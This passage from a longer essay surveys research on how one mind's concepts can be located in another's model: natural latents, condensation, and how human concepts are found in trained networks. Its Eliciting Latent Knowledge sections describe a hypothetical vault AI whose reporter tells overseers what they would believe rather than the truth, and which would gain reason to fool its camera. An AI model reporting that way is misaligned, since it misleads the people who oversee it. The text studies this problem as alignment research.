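For an ordinary tree, a rough list is enough, because the candidates overlap almost completely and differ by a few grams at most. Other cases are harder, such as Pando, a stand of aspens in Utah with about 47,000 trunks that share the same genes and grow from a single root system. An agent that counted trunks would report 47,000 trees, while one that counted organisms would report one. Cutting down half the trunks would halve the first count but leave the second unchanged.

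## When can a concept in one mind be found in another mind's model?

Suppose a woman asks a machine to protect as many of Pando's trunks as it can. She has already chosen to count trunks rather than organisms, but "trunk" is a concept in her world-model, and the machine has a different one, perhaps much better. The machine can do what she wants only if something in its model corresponds to her concept. The AI-safety researcher John Wentworth calls the difficulty of finding that correspondence the *pointers problem*. In 2025, he and David Lorell published a theorem that solves part of the problem for one class of concepts.

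### The pointers problem

*The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth, 2020) starts from two facts about human values that are hard to reconcile. The first is that people care about how things are, not about their own estimates. Someone whose friend disappeared ten years ago hopes that the friend is living happily, even if no news will ever come. The second is that the things people care about, such as happiness or trees, are latent variables in their own world-models, which they infer rather than observe directly. People also had these values long before anyone had heard of quantum fields, so the values can't take a complete physical description of the world as their input.

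In his opening example, an AI tries to learn what a person wants by showing her pictures of possible worlds and asking her to rank them. Some of these worlds have a genocide in a remote country, which the pictures may not show. To add some numbers, suppose she values a peaceful world at 100 and a world with a genocide at −1,000. When the pictures look ordinary, she allows a 1% chance of a genocide they don't show, so her estimate of the world's value is 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 1,000 = 89.

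| World | What the pictures show | Value to her | Her estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No genocide | Ordinary life | 100 | 89 |
| Genocide in the news | Mass graves | −1,000 | −1,000 |
| Genocide out of sight | Ordinary life | −1,000 | 89 |

An AI that learns from the last column will conclude that she objects to news reports of mass graves. If stopping a massacre had any visible downside, the AI would rank hiding the massacre above stopping it.

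The person in this example reasons correctly. To show that the problem doesn't depend on human irrationality, Wentworth replaces her with an idealised Bayesian agent, which updates its probabilities correctly on all its evidence. The agent has a causal model of the world, *P*ₕ, and chooses the action with the highest expected utility. Its utility function *U* takes the values *z* of the latent variables in *P*ₕ as input. The model computes a variable's value only when a decision requires it, so the agent can value the happiness of people it will never think about.

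A helper could use *P*ₕ to work out which action is best for the agent. But if the model is poor, its predictions will be wrong and the helper will choose badly. The helper could instead use a better model, with latent variables *y* in place of *z*. It would then know what each action leads to, but, as in de Blanc's crisis, *U* would not be defined for any *y*. For example, a patient in 1600 wants her four humours to be in balance. A doctor who accepts her theory will bleed her, while a doctor who uses modern medicine will find no humours to balance.

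Asking people to rank the AI's actions instead of pictures runs into the same difficulty. They would have to predict the results with their own models, which may be inaccurate or may not represent the action. Wentworth gives the example of asking someone from before modern science about genetic engineering. Watching what people do is not enough either, because most people care about strangers whose lives they can't affect, and no choice they make will reveal that.

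Some concepts, such as that of a ghost, may not correspond to anything. Wentworth is more hopeful about the concept of a tree, because looking closely at one tree tells an observer a good deal about other trees, and an alien that thinks in a completely different way could notice this too.

### Mediation and redundancy

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turn this hope into a mathematical question about two Bayesian agents, Alice and Bob. Both assign the same probability to every combination of values of two observables, *X*₁ and *X*₂. Their latent variables may still be completely different because, as Quine stressed, models that make the same predictions can have different internal structures. Alice wants to know when she can be certain that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is.

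A pack of cards is a simple, exact example. Someone secretly removes a few cards. *X*₁ is the order of the remaining cards on Monday, and *X*₂ is their order on Tuesday, after a thorough shuffle. Alice's latent variable, Λ, is the list of missing cards. It meets two conditions.

- *Mediation*: the observables are independent once Λ is known, so *P*(*x*₁, *x*₂ | λ) = *P*(*x*₁ | λ) × *P*(*x*₂ | λ). If Alice knows which cards are missing, Monday's order tells her nothing more about Tuesday's.
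- *Redundancy*: each observable is enough to work out Λ, so Λ = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂). Alice can identify the missing cards by going through the pack on either day.

A *natural latent* meets both conditions, while many variables meet only one. Monday's complete order mediates, because once you know it, you can learn nothing more about Monday's pack from Tuesday's. But it isn't redundant, because you can't recover it from Tuesday's pack. You can tell from either pack whether the ace of spades is missing, so that fact is redundant, but it doesn't mediate, because the packs also share information about the other cards. The list of missing cards is a natural latent because it contains exactly the information that the two packs have in common.

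### Why Bob's model contains Alice's concept

The central theorem is that any variable that mediates between the observables determines any redundant variable, meaning information that both observables have. This is because information can pass between the observables only through the mediator. A short calculation proves the theorem in the exact case.

Let Λ′ be redundant, so that *f*₁(*X*₁) and *f*₂(*X*₂) always equal it, and let Λ be a mediator with the value λ. Call *p* the probability, given λ, that *f*₁(*X*₁) has some particular value *v*. The probability that *f*₂(*X*₂) has the value *v* is also *p*, because the two are always equal. Given λ, the observables are independent, so the probability that both functions give *v* is *p* × *p*. But whenever one gives *v*, so does the other, which makes that probability *p*. Therefore

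*p* = *p*²

and *p* is either 0 or 1. Once λ is known, there is no doubt left about Λ′.

Wentworth and Lorell assume that Bob's latent variables mediate, meaning that they explain all the dependence between the observables. Alice's natural latent is redundant, so it is a function of Bob's latents. For example, Bob might keep track of how every card moved during the shuffle, but his records would still determine which cards were missing. Bob's latents may not be a function of Alice's, because Bob may know things that Alice doesn't. If both agents use natural latents, each agent's latent can be calculated from the other's.

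This gives an agent a way to rebind its goal when it replaces Alice's model with Bob's. If *g* is the function that takes Bob's latents to Alice's, the new utility function is *U*(*g*(λ)), where λ is now the value of Bob's latents. Following the proof, the agent can calculate *g* by using Bob's model to predict *X*₁ from λ and then applying *f*₁ to the prediction. There is only one translation here, whereas de Blanc's method searches for a translation and may find several equally good ones.

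Conversely, if Alice wants a guarantee that covers every possible Bob, her latent must be natural. Bob could choose Monday's order, *X*₁, as his latent, since *X*₁ trivially mediates between itself and *X*₂. Alice's latent would then be a function of his only if it could be calculated from *X*₁ alone. Bob could also choose *X*₂, so her latent must be recoverable from each observable separately, which is the redundancy condition.

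Suppose Alice's latent also includes whether the lamp in the sealed box is on. Her latent still mediates between the packs, but neither pack reveals the state of the lamp, so Bob can leave it out. He may also be able to leave out a stranger's happiness if nothing that both agents predict gives evidence of it.

The converse is less restrictive in practice than it sounds, because it covers even odd minds, such as one whose only concept of a pack is a memorised list of the cards in Monday's order. Minds that summarise what they see might share many concepts that aren't natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell allow for this by claiming the converse only "absent further constraints".

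### Gas and coins

Few things in nature meet the conditions exactly, so the theorem has an approximate version. It measures error in bits of *entropy*, or remaining uncertainty. The result of a fair coin flip has an entropy of one bit before anyone looks. With two observables, if the mediator falls short by ε₁ bits and each observable leaves at most ε₂ bits of uncertainty about the redundant variable, then

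uncertainty about the redundant variable, given the mediator ≤ ε₁ + 2ε₂

Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas that has settled to an even temperature in a closed container. Two separate small chunks of the gas reveal almost exactly the same temperature, which is redundancy. Even a cubic millimetre of air contains about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ molecules, and their average energy gives the temperature to within a few millionths of a degree. Mediation holds because the motion is chaotic. Wentworth explains in a progress report, *The Plan* (2025), that each collision amplifies any uncertainty about how the molecules are moving. After a short time, only the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume are useful for predicting what the gas will do. This holds for a superintelligence as well as a person, provided each has some uncertainty about the initial state.

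Any model that explains how separate parts of the gas are related has to contain the temperature in some form, even if it never mentions atoms. De Blanc's temperature-keeping agent is an easy case for this reason, which is more basic than the existence of a formula.

Wentworth and Lorell's numerical example uses a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. An observer flips it 1,000 times and notes the median result, which is whichever side came up more often, then repeats this with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates exactly, because the flips are independent once it is known. The median is nearly redundant, because both batches usually have the same median unless the bias is close to one half. A batch of 1,000 flips measures the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is nearly a 50/50 chance for the roughly 6% of possible coins whose bias is that close to one half.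 This suggests an average uncertainty of about 0.06 bits, and the exact calculation gives 0.058. By the theorem, the bias then determines the first batch's median to within about 0.12 bits. A more careful version of the proof lowers this bound to 0.058.

These figures are about the median, which is not a natural latent. If the first batch has 700 heads, the second will probably have close to 700 too, but knowing only that the first batch was "mostly heads" wouldn't tell you that. The two batches share nearly four bits of information, and the median accounts for less than one bit.

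The bias is a better candidate, but it has to be rounded, because no finite number of flips reveals it exactly. If we round it to the nearest tenth, each batch leaves about a third of a bit of uncertainty about the rounded value, and the batches still share a little under one bit of information that the rounded value doesn't explain. Finer rounding reduces the second error and increases the first. So the bias is approximately natural at best, and the errors can be a sizeable fraction of the information the concept contains.

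### What the guarantee assumes

Alice and Bob have to agree about the observables, but an agent usually changes its ontology because the new model makes different and better predictions. The pointers problem also arises because the helper predicts better than the person it helps. But Wentworth and Lorell only require two parts of the world that both models predict equally well. They suggest that scientists could use this to check whether a concept is likely to survive a future theory.

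Newtonian mass shows what such a check would achieve. At everyday speeds, a balance and a collision experiment can both measure a body's mass, and Newton's and Einstein's theories predict practically the same results. Einstein's theory must therefore contain a quantity that matches Newtonian mass in these experiments, and both rest mass and relativistic mass do. A match isn't guaranteed at high speeds, where these two quantities differ.

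The agents must also divide what they observe in the same way. Alice separated Monday's pack from Tuesday's. If Bob instead treats the top half of the pack on both days as one observable and the bottom half on both days as the other, Alice's concept is no longer natural for this division, because the top half usually doesn't show which cards are missing from the whole pack. Wentworth and Lorell call the assumption of a shared division crucial, and usually imagine observables that are far apart in space or time. That choice is reasonable for gases, but an agent that has changed its mind about what space and time are may divide things differently. Agents that agree on a division already share part of an ontology.

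Even if the agents agree on both points, there may be no natural latent to find. An exact one exists only if some function of *X*₁ always equals some function of *X*₂, and if the observables are independent once that common value is known. A single pair of coin flips fails this test. With the same uniform range of possible biases, the probabilities are

- both heads: 1/3
- both tails: 1/3
- heads then tails: 1/6
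- tails then heads: 1/6

All four results are possible, so the only thing the two flips are certain to share is a constant, such as "it was a flip". A constant doesn't mediate between the flips, because they match two thirds of the time, while independent flips would match half the time. The bias does explain this pattern, and Alice may care about it a lot, but she can learn very little about it from one flip. Bob could use the first flip as his latent variable instead and make the same predictions.

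The warm air in a greenhouse can lack a single natural latent for a different reason. If the heater is on and the glass is cold, the air near the heater is warmer than the air near the glass, so you can't infer the temperature of one chunk from another. Two neighbouring chunks near the heater may still share a natural latent, and two near the glass may share a different one.

### Would happiness qualify?

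The examples that make natural latents convincing are mostly physical. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) criticizes the work for relying on gases, dogs and biased coins, and rarely mentioning friendship, loyalty or goodness. Yet the theory was developed to find out what human values refer to.

Suppose a person's mood is good or bad with equal probability. Her smile matches her mood 90% of the time, and so do her words. If nothing else connects the smile and the words, mood perfectly mediates between them. But her smile leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about her mood, so the theorem guarantees only that Bob's latents determine her mood to within 0.94 bits. This guarantee is almost useless, because her mood has only one bit of uncertainty to begin with.

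More evidence reduces uncertainty, so Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping observables, for example by comparing 500 rolls of a die with another 500 instead of comparing single rolls. If each of our two observables consisted of nine independent signs of mood, each 90% reliable, seeing one group would leave at most about 0.01 bits of uncertainty about the mood. People express their moods in many ways, so happiness may well be redundant enough.

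But the signs probably aren't independent given the mood. A polite person smiles and says she is well whatever she feels, so the variable that best explains both her smile and her words is the mood she wants to show. A helper that attached its goal to that variable would encourage her to keep smiling, which is the same failure as with the pictures of the hidden genocide. To rule this out, the observables would have to include things she can't control for the sake of appearances, such as the activity of different parts of her brain.

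If we compare her brain on Monday with her brain on Tuesday, her mood may persist, but her memories, character and health do too. All of these connect the two days, so mood alone doesn't mediate between them. The natural latent, if there is one, includes everything that persists, and the theorem doesn't separate happiness from the rest.

A commenter on *The Plan* argues that love, humour and probably consciousness may be natural for humans but less so for an AI, because these concepts depend on the kind of mind that uses them. The theorem partly answers this doubt. Whether a natural latent exists depends on the observables, not the observer, so if humour were a natural latent of human behaviour, any model that fully explained the behaviour would contain it, but only in the sense that some function could recover it from the model's latents. That function could be extremely complicated, and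 an AI that had no use for the concept might never calculate it.

The commenter also accuses Wentworth of building a general theory from too few examples, a mistake that Francis Bacon attributed to the followers of Aristotle. In particular, the commenter doubts that a single object, such as one rigid body, and a general category, such as trees, should count as the same sort of thing. *A Test Suite for Concepts* responds to this kind of worry with a list of cases to work through, including balls in general and a particular ball, dogs in general and a particular dog, and two much harder concepts, monogamy and consciousness.

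Commenters there proposed chairs and honesty as examples. Rocking chairs, stools and airplane seats have little in common except that one person can sit on them, so the pattern that unites them depends on the human body. An observer who knows what human bodies are like could still recognize it. Honesty is a harder case. People who put out ant traps deceive the ants, but few would call this dishonest, perhaps because people don't regard ants as partners in communication. One commenter worries that honesty may apply only between agents of similar standing, in which case a superintelligent AI could have the concept without applying it to its dealings with humans. Another points out that "dishonest" already implies disapproval, which may be why people hesitate to use the word for an ambush in wartime. If so, two minds could agree on every fact about an ambush and still disagree about whether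 it was dishonest.

An alternative approach allows concepts to change. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) starts from the observation that cultures with no contact arrive at similar concepts, such as water, but that the boundaries of concepts keep moving. Its question is which structures agents with overlapping experience can reproduce in each other with as little communication as possible. A good division of experience has parts that neither duplicate each other nor add anything that wasn't in the original experience. This fits the history of terms like "planet" better than a fixed natural latent does. But a designer whose machine has a goal about one of these concepts would want to know where its boundary was going to move, and a description of how boundaries change doesn't by itself determine whether the machine's goal should change too.

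### Condensation

The bundle of mood, memory and character shows why a theory of concepts might need to handle several latent variables at once. In his theory of *condensation*, published in 2025, Sam Eisenstat does this by asking how to organise information so that it is easy to use. Demski (2025), in *Condensation*, explains the theory with an information desk where visitors ask one or more questions at a time. The clerks keep their information in notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. When a visitor asks a set of questions, a clerk has to fetch every notebook with a matching tag. The information is better organised when the clerks fetch less text in total.

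If fluid mechanics and population dynamics both use differential equations, it helps to put the equations in a separate notebook with both tags. Then the clerk doesn't have to fetch the same material twice for a visitor who asks about both subjects. The notebooks correspond to latent variables, and the tags show which observables each variable contributes to.

Kirchner (2026) works through a small case in *Elementary condensation*. A fair coin chooses a topic, animals or tools. Three words are then picked at random, each either "cat" or "dog" if the topic is animals, or "hammer" or "saw" if it is tools. There are four bits of information, one for the topic and one for each choice of word. The table shows how many bits a clerk has to read under different filing systems (the single block is an addition to Kirchner's cases).

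| How the information is filed | Word 1 | Words 1 and 2 | Words 2 and 3 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each word separately | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Everything in one block | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Topic shared by words 2 and 3 only | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Topic shared by all three words | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Lowest possible | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The single block takes up as little space as possible, but a clerk has to read all of it to answer any question. Demski's later post, *Condensation and relevance*, contrasts this kind of compression, which mashes information together, with condensation, which sorts it into separate droplets. Only the system that gives the topic its own notebook, with tags for all three words, lets the clerk read the minimum for every question. Eisenstat calls this a *perfect condensation*.

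The topic is also an exact natural latent, since any one word reveals it and the words are independent once it is known. Gillen and Chiang (2026) prove in *A summary of condensation* that one can always turn a natural latent into a condensation. Condensation also covers cases with several levels. In one of their examples, 36 points on a plane form four clusters in two groups. The best filing system they consider has a variable for the centre of each cluster, one for the centre of each group and one for the shape that all the clusters share. A forester could similarly sort observations of trees into what is true of all trees, of oaks and of one particular oak.

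This partly separates the variables in the bundle. A woman's character affects what she does for decades, while her mood this week affects only this week, so they contribute to different observations and belong in different notebooks. But the theory merges any two variables that contribute to exactly the same observations. If she is ill and unhappy for exactly the same week, the illness and the unhappiness go into one notebook.

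Eisenstat's main result is an agreement theorem. If two agents have perfect condensations of the same observables, each variable in one is a function of the variables in the other that have all of its tags, and possibly more. This is weaker than a one-to-one match, because the agents may divide information differently between the levels. When there is only one shared variable, as in the example with the three words, no other variable has all of its tags and more, so the theorem reduces to the one about natural latents.

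Perfect condensation is at least as demanding as redundancy, because each variable must be recoverable from any single observable it contributes to. Demski notes that perfect condensation isn't always possible, even approximately. Suppose a light is on exactly when two fair coins show different sides. Any two of these three observables are independent, so no pair has any information to store in a shared variable. But any two determine the third, so all three together contain only two bits. Storing them separately takes three bits, so perfect condensation is impossible in this case.

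In *Research directions in condensation*, Eisenstat (2026) tries to relax the requirement. In an *almost perfect condensation*, a large enough group of observations has to reveal a variable, but a single observation doesn't have to. He imagines a bag of dice with different biases, where each observation is the sum of rolling two of the dice. One sum gives little information about either die, but the biases can be recovered if each die contributes to enough sums and the pairs are varied enough. This is closer to how people learn about each other's happiness or character. Eisenstat says agreement theorems can be proved for such cases, but he only describes them informally and calls the example artificial. *Relating almost perfect condensation conditions* has since attempted to connect his new conditions with the original cost in bits.

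In other cases, there may be no unique set of concepts to find. For example, a walker takes 1,000 random steps left or right. One observer summarises the walk by the position at step 500, then at steps 250 and 750, and so on. Another starts with step 480. Both summaries are sensible, but they use different variables, even though the positions at steps 480 and 500 are usually only a few steps apart. Eisenstat expects a few of one observer's variables to nearly determine each of the other's, without a one-to-one match. This might be good enough for a goal if small errors don't matter. Eisenstat raises a similar difficulty about trees. The overall shape of a tree and the shape of one branch are separate variables only if the branch is much smaller than the tree.

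Demski adds two reasons to doubt that real minds organise information this way. The theory ignores how much computation is needed to use information, so a notebook that would take a century to decode counts as no worse than a readable one. The rule that a clerk must fetch every notebook with a matching tag also seems artificial, although the results depend on it.

Kirchner made a first attempt to apply the score to language models. He compared three ways of splitting a small model's internal activity into features: a *sparse autoencoder*, which looks for features that are rarely active; principal component analysis, a standard statistical method; and random directions, as a control. On artificial data with seven planted concepts, the autoencoder got 86% of the way to the best possible score. It also did best on the openings of children's stories. Principal component analysis did better on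 a task where the shared concept was which of fifty words had come first, because the autoencoder split that concept into separate features for single words.

None of the methods found much in random passages from the web. Kirchner's observables were the words at fixed positions in a passage, and he suggests that grammatical units such as phrases might have worked better. He says he didn't test the agreement theorem, and proposes doing so by training two autoencoders from different random starting points and checking whether they find the same concepts.

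## Can human concepts be found inside trained neural networks?

Nobody writes down the ontology of a modern AI system. Engineers choose the layout of a neural network, fill it with random numbers called *weights*, and adjust the weights a little at a time until the network's outputs score well on training examples. Through this process, the network develops its own ways of representing things like trees or diamonds, as patterns in its *activations*, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next. If training also gives the network goals, those goals don't appear in its code. AIXI-atomic's programmers, by contrast, wrote both the list of what exists and the rule for scoring it.

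The reader who objected to Arbital's hand-written diamond goal expected agents to learn in this way. The reader who commented on Armstrong's typology in 2011 added that a realistic agent would constantly have to extend its designers' values to new situations, long before it discovered any new physics, and that if it did this well in ordinary cases, it would almost certainly keep doing so in an ontological crisis.

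The objection is right about how people build AI. A language model learns the word "carbon" from texts that also discuss protons and quarks, so it doesn't discover later that carbon atoms have parts. But someone still has to find the concept in the network that a goal should refer to, and good results in ordinary cases are only weak evidence that they have found it. If a designer rewards results that look right to her, a network that uses the wrong concepts may earn the same rewards.

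### The guarded diamond

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) turned this difficulty into a research problem. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI that controls a vault and protects a diamond from thieves. A network called the predictor takes in the camera's video so far and a plan for operating the vault's machinery, and predicts the video the camera would record if the plan went ahead. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI searches for a plan whose video they would rate highly. Many plans are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one of them might let a thief swap the diamond for a fake, or put a screen in front of the camera, while the video still looks perfect.

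To predict that video correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the thief and the screen. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) therefore wants to add a *reporter*, a second set of outputs that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" *Eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK) is the problem of training the reporter to answer from what the predictor represents, including things the camera doesn't show. *ARC's first technical report* describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's, and calls this closely related to ontology identification.

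The obvious method is to train the reporter on simple cases, where people are certain what happened, and hope that it also answers correctly on hard ones. But two very different reporters would pass this training.

- The *direct translator* calculates each human concept from the predictor's variables. If the predictor records what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is inside the vault.
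- The *human simulator* takes only the plan and the videos from the predictor. It works out what a person who saw them would believe, and reports that.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Translator: is the diamond there? | Simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays put | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it behind a screen | The diamond | No | Yes |

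People can correctly label the safe diamond and the open theft, and the reporters give the same answers in both cases. Their answers differ only for the hidden theft, which nobody can label correctly. An AI that used the simulator's answers to choose its plans would have a reason to fool the camera.

Labelling mistakes give the simulator an advantage in training. If a glass copy fools people in 10 of 1,000 training cases, the translator's answers will differ from 10 labels, while the simulator's will match all of them.

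Christiano and colleagues assume for simplicity that both the predictor and the human reason with a tidy network of variables linked by probabilities. They admit that a real predictor would be messier, but doubt that this would make an honest reporter easier to train. They find deep changes in physics useful as examples of a mismatch between the predictor's concepts and the human's, though they don't think a mismatch of this kind is very likely. They worry more about networks whose computation has no short explanation in human terms. A network might also predict society from general principles about how ideas spread, without representing what individual people want.

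### Can training favour the translator?

Christiano and colleagues consider several ways to make training produce the translator rather than the simulator, and look for a conceivable case in which each one fails. One method is to penalise complicated reporters. This could favour the translator, which needs only a rule for each concept, while the simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. But the translator's rules get longer as the predictor's model becomes less like the human one, while the simulator stays the same size, so the penalty could end up favouring the simulator.

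Suppose, for example, that the simulator takes a million bits, and the translator takes 50,000 bits for each level of description between everyday objects and the predictor's variables. If these levels are rigid bodies, molecules, atoms and fields, the translator takes 200,000 bits and is much simpler. With more than 20 levels, the simulator is simpler. Physics probably doesn't have that many useful levels, and Christiano and colleagues concede that this kind of example isn't realistic. Still, the example shows how a better theory in the predictor can make the honest reporter harder to learn.

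Penalising a reporter for waiting until the predictor has finished the video leads to a similar problem. The penalty is meant to favour the translator, which needs only the earlier steps, where the predictor represents the diamond itself. But suppose a robber first rigs the camera so that nobody could ever notice a theft, and only later decides whether to steal. Once the camera is rigged, a bad reporter can already tell that people will believe the diamond is safe, so it could save time by answering "yes" before the predictor has worked out whether the theft happens.

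The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, because the translator gives different answers for two worlds that look the same on camera, while the simulator gives the same answer for both. But a dishonest reporter could get the reward by adding random variation. A more promising method compares answers across many inputs. If two plans and their videos are nearly identical, and the reporter mentions tampering only for the one where a person could see it, the reporter is probably a simulator. A simulator could still avoid detection by keeping its answers consistent across inputs, although this would take much more computation.

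ARC counts a method as a failure if it fails in any conceivable case. Its counterexamples therefore show that these methods are not guaranteed to work, but they do not show how often ordinary training would produce a simulator.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a general result of this kind. In their main example, a system answers questions about the weather from readings of temperature, rainfall and wind. If someone asks whether the sun was shining and nobody measured sunshine, the evaluator can't grade the answer against the truth, only against her own best guess. Writing *Y* for the unknown fact, the system could follow either of two rules:

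- honest: give the value of *Y* that is most probable given what the *system* observes and believes
- simulated: give the value of *Y* that is most probable given what the *evaluator* observes

If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, both rules get a perfect training score. A training method that does not favor one equally capable agent over another may then produce the simulator. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training in a pattern the system can learn, every fully capable agent will be a simulator.

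The argument depends on the fact that feedback on behaviour can't distinguish two agents that behave identically. The theorem doesn't show that the simulator is the more likely outcome, and it doesn't rule out methods that examine the system's internal workings. Friedl and colleagues also simplify the problem by assuming that the system and its developers share the same variables, and that every question unambiguously names one of them. Even with the problem of reference set aside in this way, honesty isn't guaranteed, so a designer needs both a correct translation of "diamond" and a reporter that uses it. Friedl and colleagues note that without shared variables, it is hard even to define an honest answer to a question about something that doesn't exist in the system's model.

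*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes using simulation by training a model to answer for overseers of varying quality, then having it answer for an ideal one. A perfect simulation of someone who can't be fooled would be as good as a translation. But no training example comes from an ideal overseer, so the model has to extrapolate, and the examples may fit more than one idea of what "ideal" means.

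### From a finite set of judgements to a whole concept

Some researchers have argued that a method would be suspiciously powerful if it could take a limited set of human judgements and automatically locate the matching concept in a network. They require that the method never answer "yes" when the true answer is "no", and that it correctly answer "yes" in at least one case that people couldn't judge.

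A designer might have 1,000 possible plans for the vault. People can judge 600 of them, and the diamond is in fact safe in 50 of the other 400. The method identifies at least one of the 50. Since the method's "yes" answers are always right, the designer can add this case to the training data and run the method again, perhaps with a new predictor. If the guarantees hold every time, the designer will find all 50 safe plans in at most 50 rounds, and the answer for the other 350 must be "no", so human judgements are needed only for the first 600.

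This may seem stranger for a pet dog than for a diamond. Suppose a surgical robot rebuilds the dog as its own mirror image. All its organs work, but it will starve because its reversed molecules can't digest any food on Earth. An owner who had never heard of mirror-image molecules could give thousands of correct judgements about healthy dogs without any of them showing whether this dog counts as healthy. Yet turning a dog around does it no harm, and neither does replacing a diamond with its mirror image. To treat all these cases correctly, the method seems to need information that the owner's judgements don't contain.

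One reply is that the information comes from the assumptions. Anyone who assumes that every case has a true answer, and that the method never gets a "yes" wrong, has already assumed that the boundary of "healthy" exists and that the method stays within it. Another reply is that the reporter could call the mirror-image dog ambiguous. The vault's AI could then choose a plan that clearly keeps the diamond safe, even if no one knew where the concept ends. On this view, the repeated process would stop at some limited set of clear cases.

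The argument doesn't prove that automatic identification is impossible, because the researchers who made it haven't found a formal contradiction. The reply about ambiguous cases is the most useful to designers, who rarely need an answer to every question. But it requires a reporter that can recognise ambiguity, and recent experiments suggest that current methods are bad at this.

### Reading a verdict from the activations

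Experimenters usually look for a concept with a *probe*, a small classifier that they train on a network's activations. A *linear* probe multiplies each activation by a number and adds up the results. If the total is high, the probe predicts that the concept is present.

One experiment comes close to ARC's thought experiment. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), Mallen and Belrose found that linear probes could recover correct answers from "quirky" language models even when the models' outputs were wrong. These models had learned to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in a question. The result is encouraging, but the experimenters had added the errors to models that already had the right answers. It might not hold for a network that learned to simulate people from the start.

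Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a small language model whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, and the other half contained one change that made them invalid. The model answered "yes" every time, so it was right half the time. A linear probe reached an AUC of 0.96, which means it had a 96% chance of scoring a randomly chosen valid conclusion above a randomly chosen invalid one. Guessing would give 50%. The probe also worked on types of argument that it hadn't seen in training, and it still reached 0.90 when the invalid conclusions used exactly the same words as the valid ones.

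Most of this information was also present in the model's output scores. A language model gives a score to each possible next word and normally outputs the word with the highest score. The gap between the scores for "yes" and "no" also separated valid conclusions from invalid ones, with an AUC of 0.89. But the gaps all favored "yes", and were shifted about 4.6 standard deviations from where they should have been. Moving the cut-off between "yes" and "no" by one fixed amount raised the model's accuracy from 50% to 81%, and showing the model four worked examples had almost the same effect. In a larger model of the same family, the probe's AUC was only 0.008 higher than that of the output scores.

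Villuri and colleagues also tested a task where the model had to work out an ant's final position on a grid. On long paths, the AUC was only 0.58 for the probe and 0.54 for the output scores, both close to the 0.5 expected from chance. This is a useful check that the probe does not find hidden knowledge in every task. They warn that in the usual experiments, where the model writes its answer freely, ten simple features of the visible text did at least as well as probes.

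These experiments show that a network can contain a verdict that it doesn't output, but not whether that verdict is a translation or a simulation. The labels in the logic test are exact, but a careful person would assign the same ones, so the probe could have found either "this follows" or "a careful person would say that this follows". Telling these apart requires cases where the experimenter knows the truth and most people would get it wrong.

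### Truth and other salient features

Some methods don't use human labels. One searches for a direction in the activations along which a statement and its denial get confident, opposite scores. Truth has this property, but so does "a conservative would agree with this".

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a related method that worked well on a task where models are much better than people. It was right 80% of the time, the same as training on correct labels, while human annotators were right about 60% of the time. The method failed on a deliberately impossible task, which was to predict the choices of an imagined person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun. The model was asked only which of two poems was better, so it had no reason to connect its concept of good poetry with the sun.

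In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a range of such methods, along with methods that train on easy questions with the aim of generalising to hard ones. When they added a note to maths problems saying that a character agreed with one of the solutions, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. Nearly every method sorted statements from politicians and other public figures by political leaning rather than accuracy, even when the prompt was about accuracy.

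Like Lewis's measure of naturalness, these methods can pick out a property the designer didn't mean. The network's training determines which properties stand out, whereas for Lewis physics does.

Canavan and colleagues also tested whether the methods could recognise questions without a definite answer. They mixed solutions to maths problems with political opinions about what people ought to do. An ideal method would give the solutions very high or very low scores and put the opinions in the middle. They measured how much of the spread in scores came from the maths, where 50% would mean the method was equally confident about both. No method reached 60%, even though some judged the maths well. A reporter built this way would probably give a confident answer about the mirror-image dog.

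A concept found in a network may also depend on how things are worded. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) examined ten language models from four families. They altered true and false statements without changing what a reader would need to know to judge them, by adding typos, using odd word order, negating them or translating them into French and Spanish. On simple statements in their original form, probes of one widely used model had an AUC of at least 0.96. The AUC fell as the text became more unusual, for every type of probe and every model. Haller and colleagues trained new probes on each altered version of the text, so the fall came from the activations and not from applying an old probe to new sentences.

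Some of the drop may come from mistakes in the automatic translations and negations. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) also reports more encouraging results, with probes generalising reasonably well under limited supervision. But even a modest dependence on wording matters for a goal that has to survive a change of ontology, because a new theory usually comes with a new vocabulary. A probe for "the diamond is safe" that only works on familiar descriptions might fail when the system starts to describe diamonds differently.

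In *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (2022), Lovering and Pavlick turned the philosopher Jerry Fodor's criteria for having a concept into tests, which they ran on neural networks using a simple visual task. The networks passed tests for *groundedness*, a reliable link between an internal representation and the thing in the world, and for *modularity*, the separation of one concept from another. This is evidence that trained networks can have concepts that refer to things in the world in a fairly ordinary sense. But the experimenters chose the concepts in advance, and the pictures left little doubt about what each one covered.

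### Do networks converge on the same concepts?

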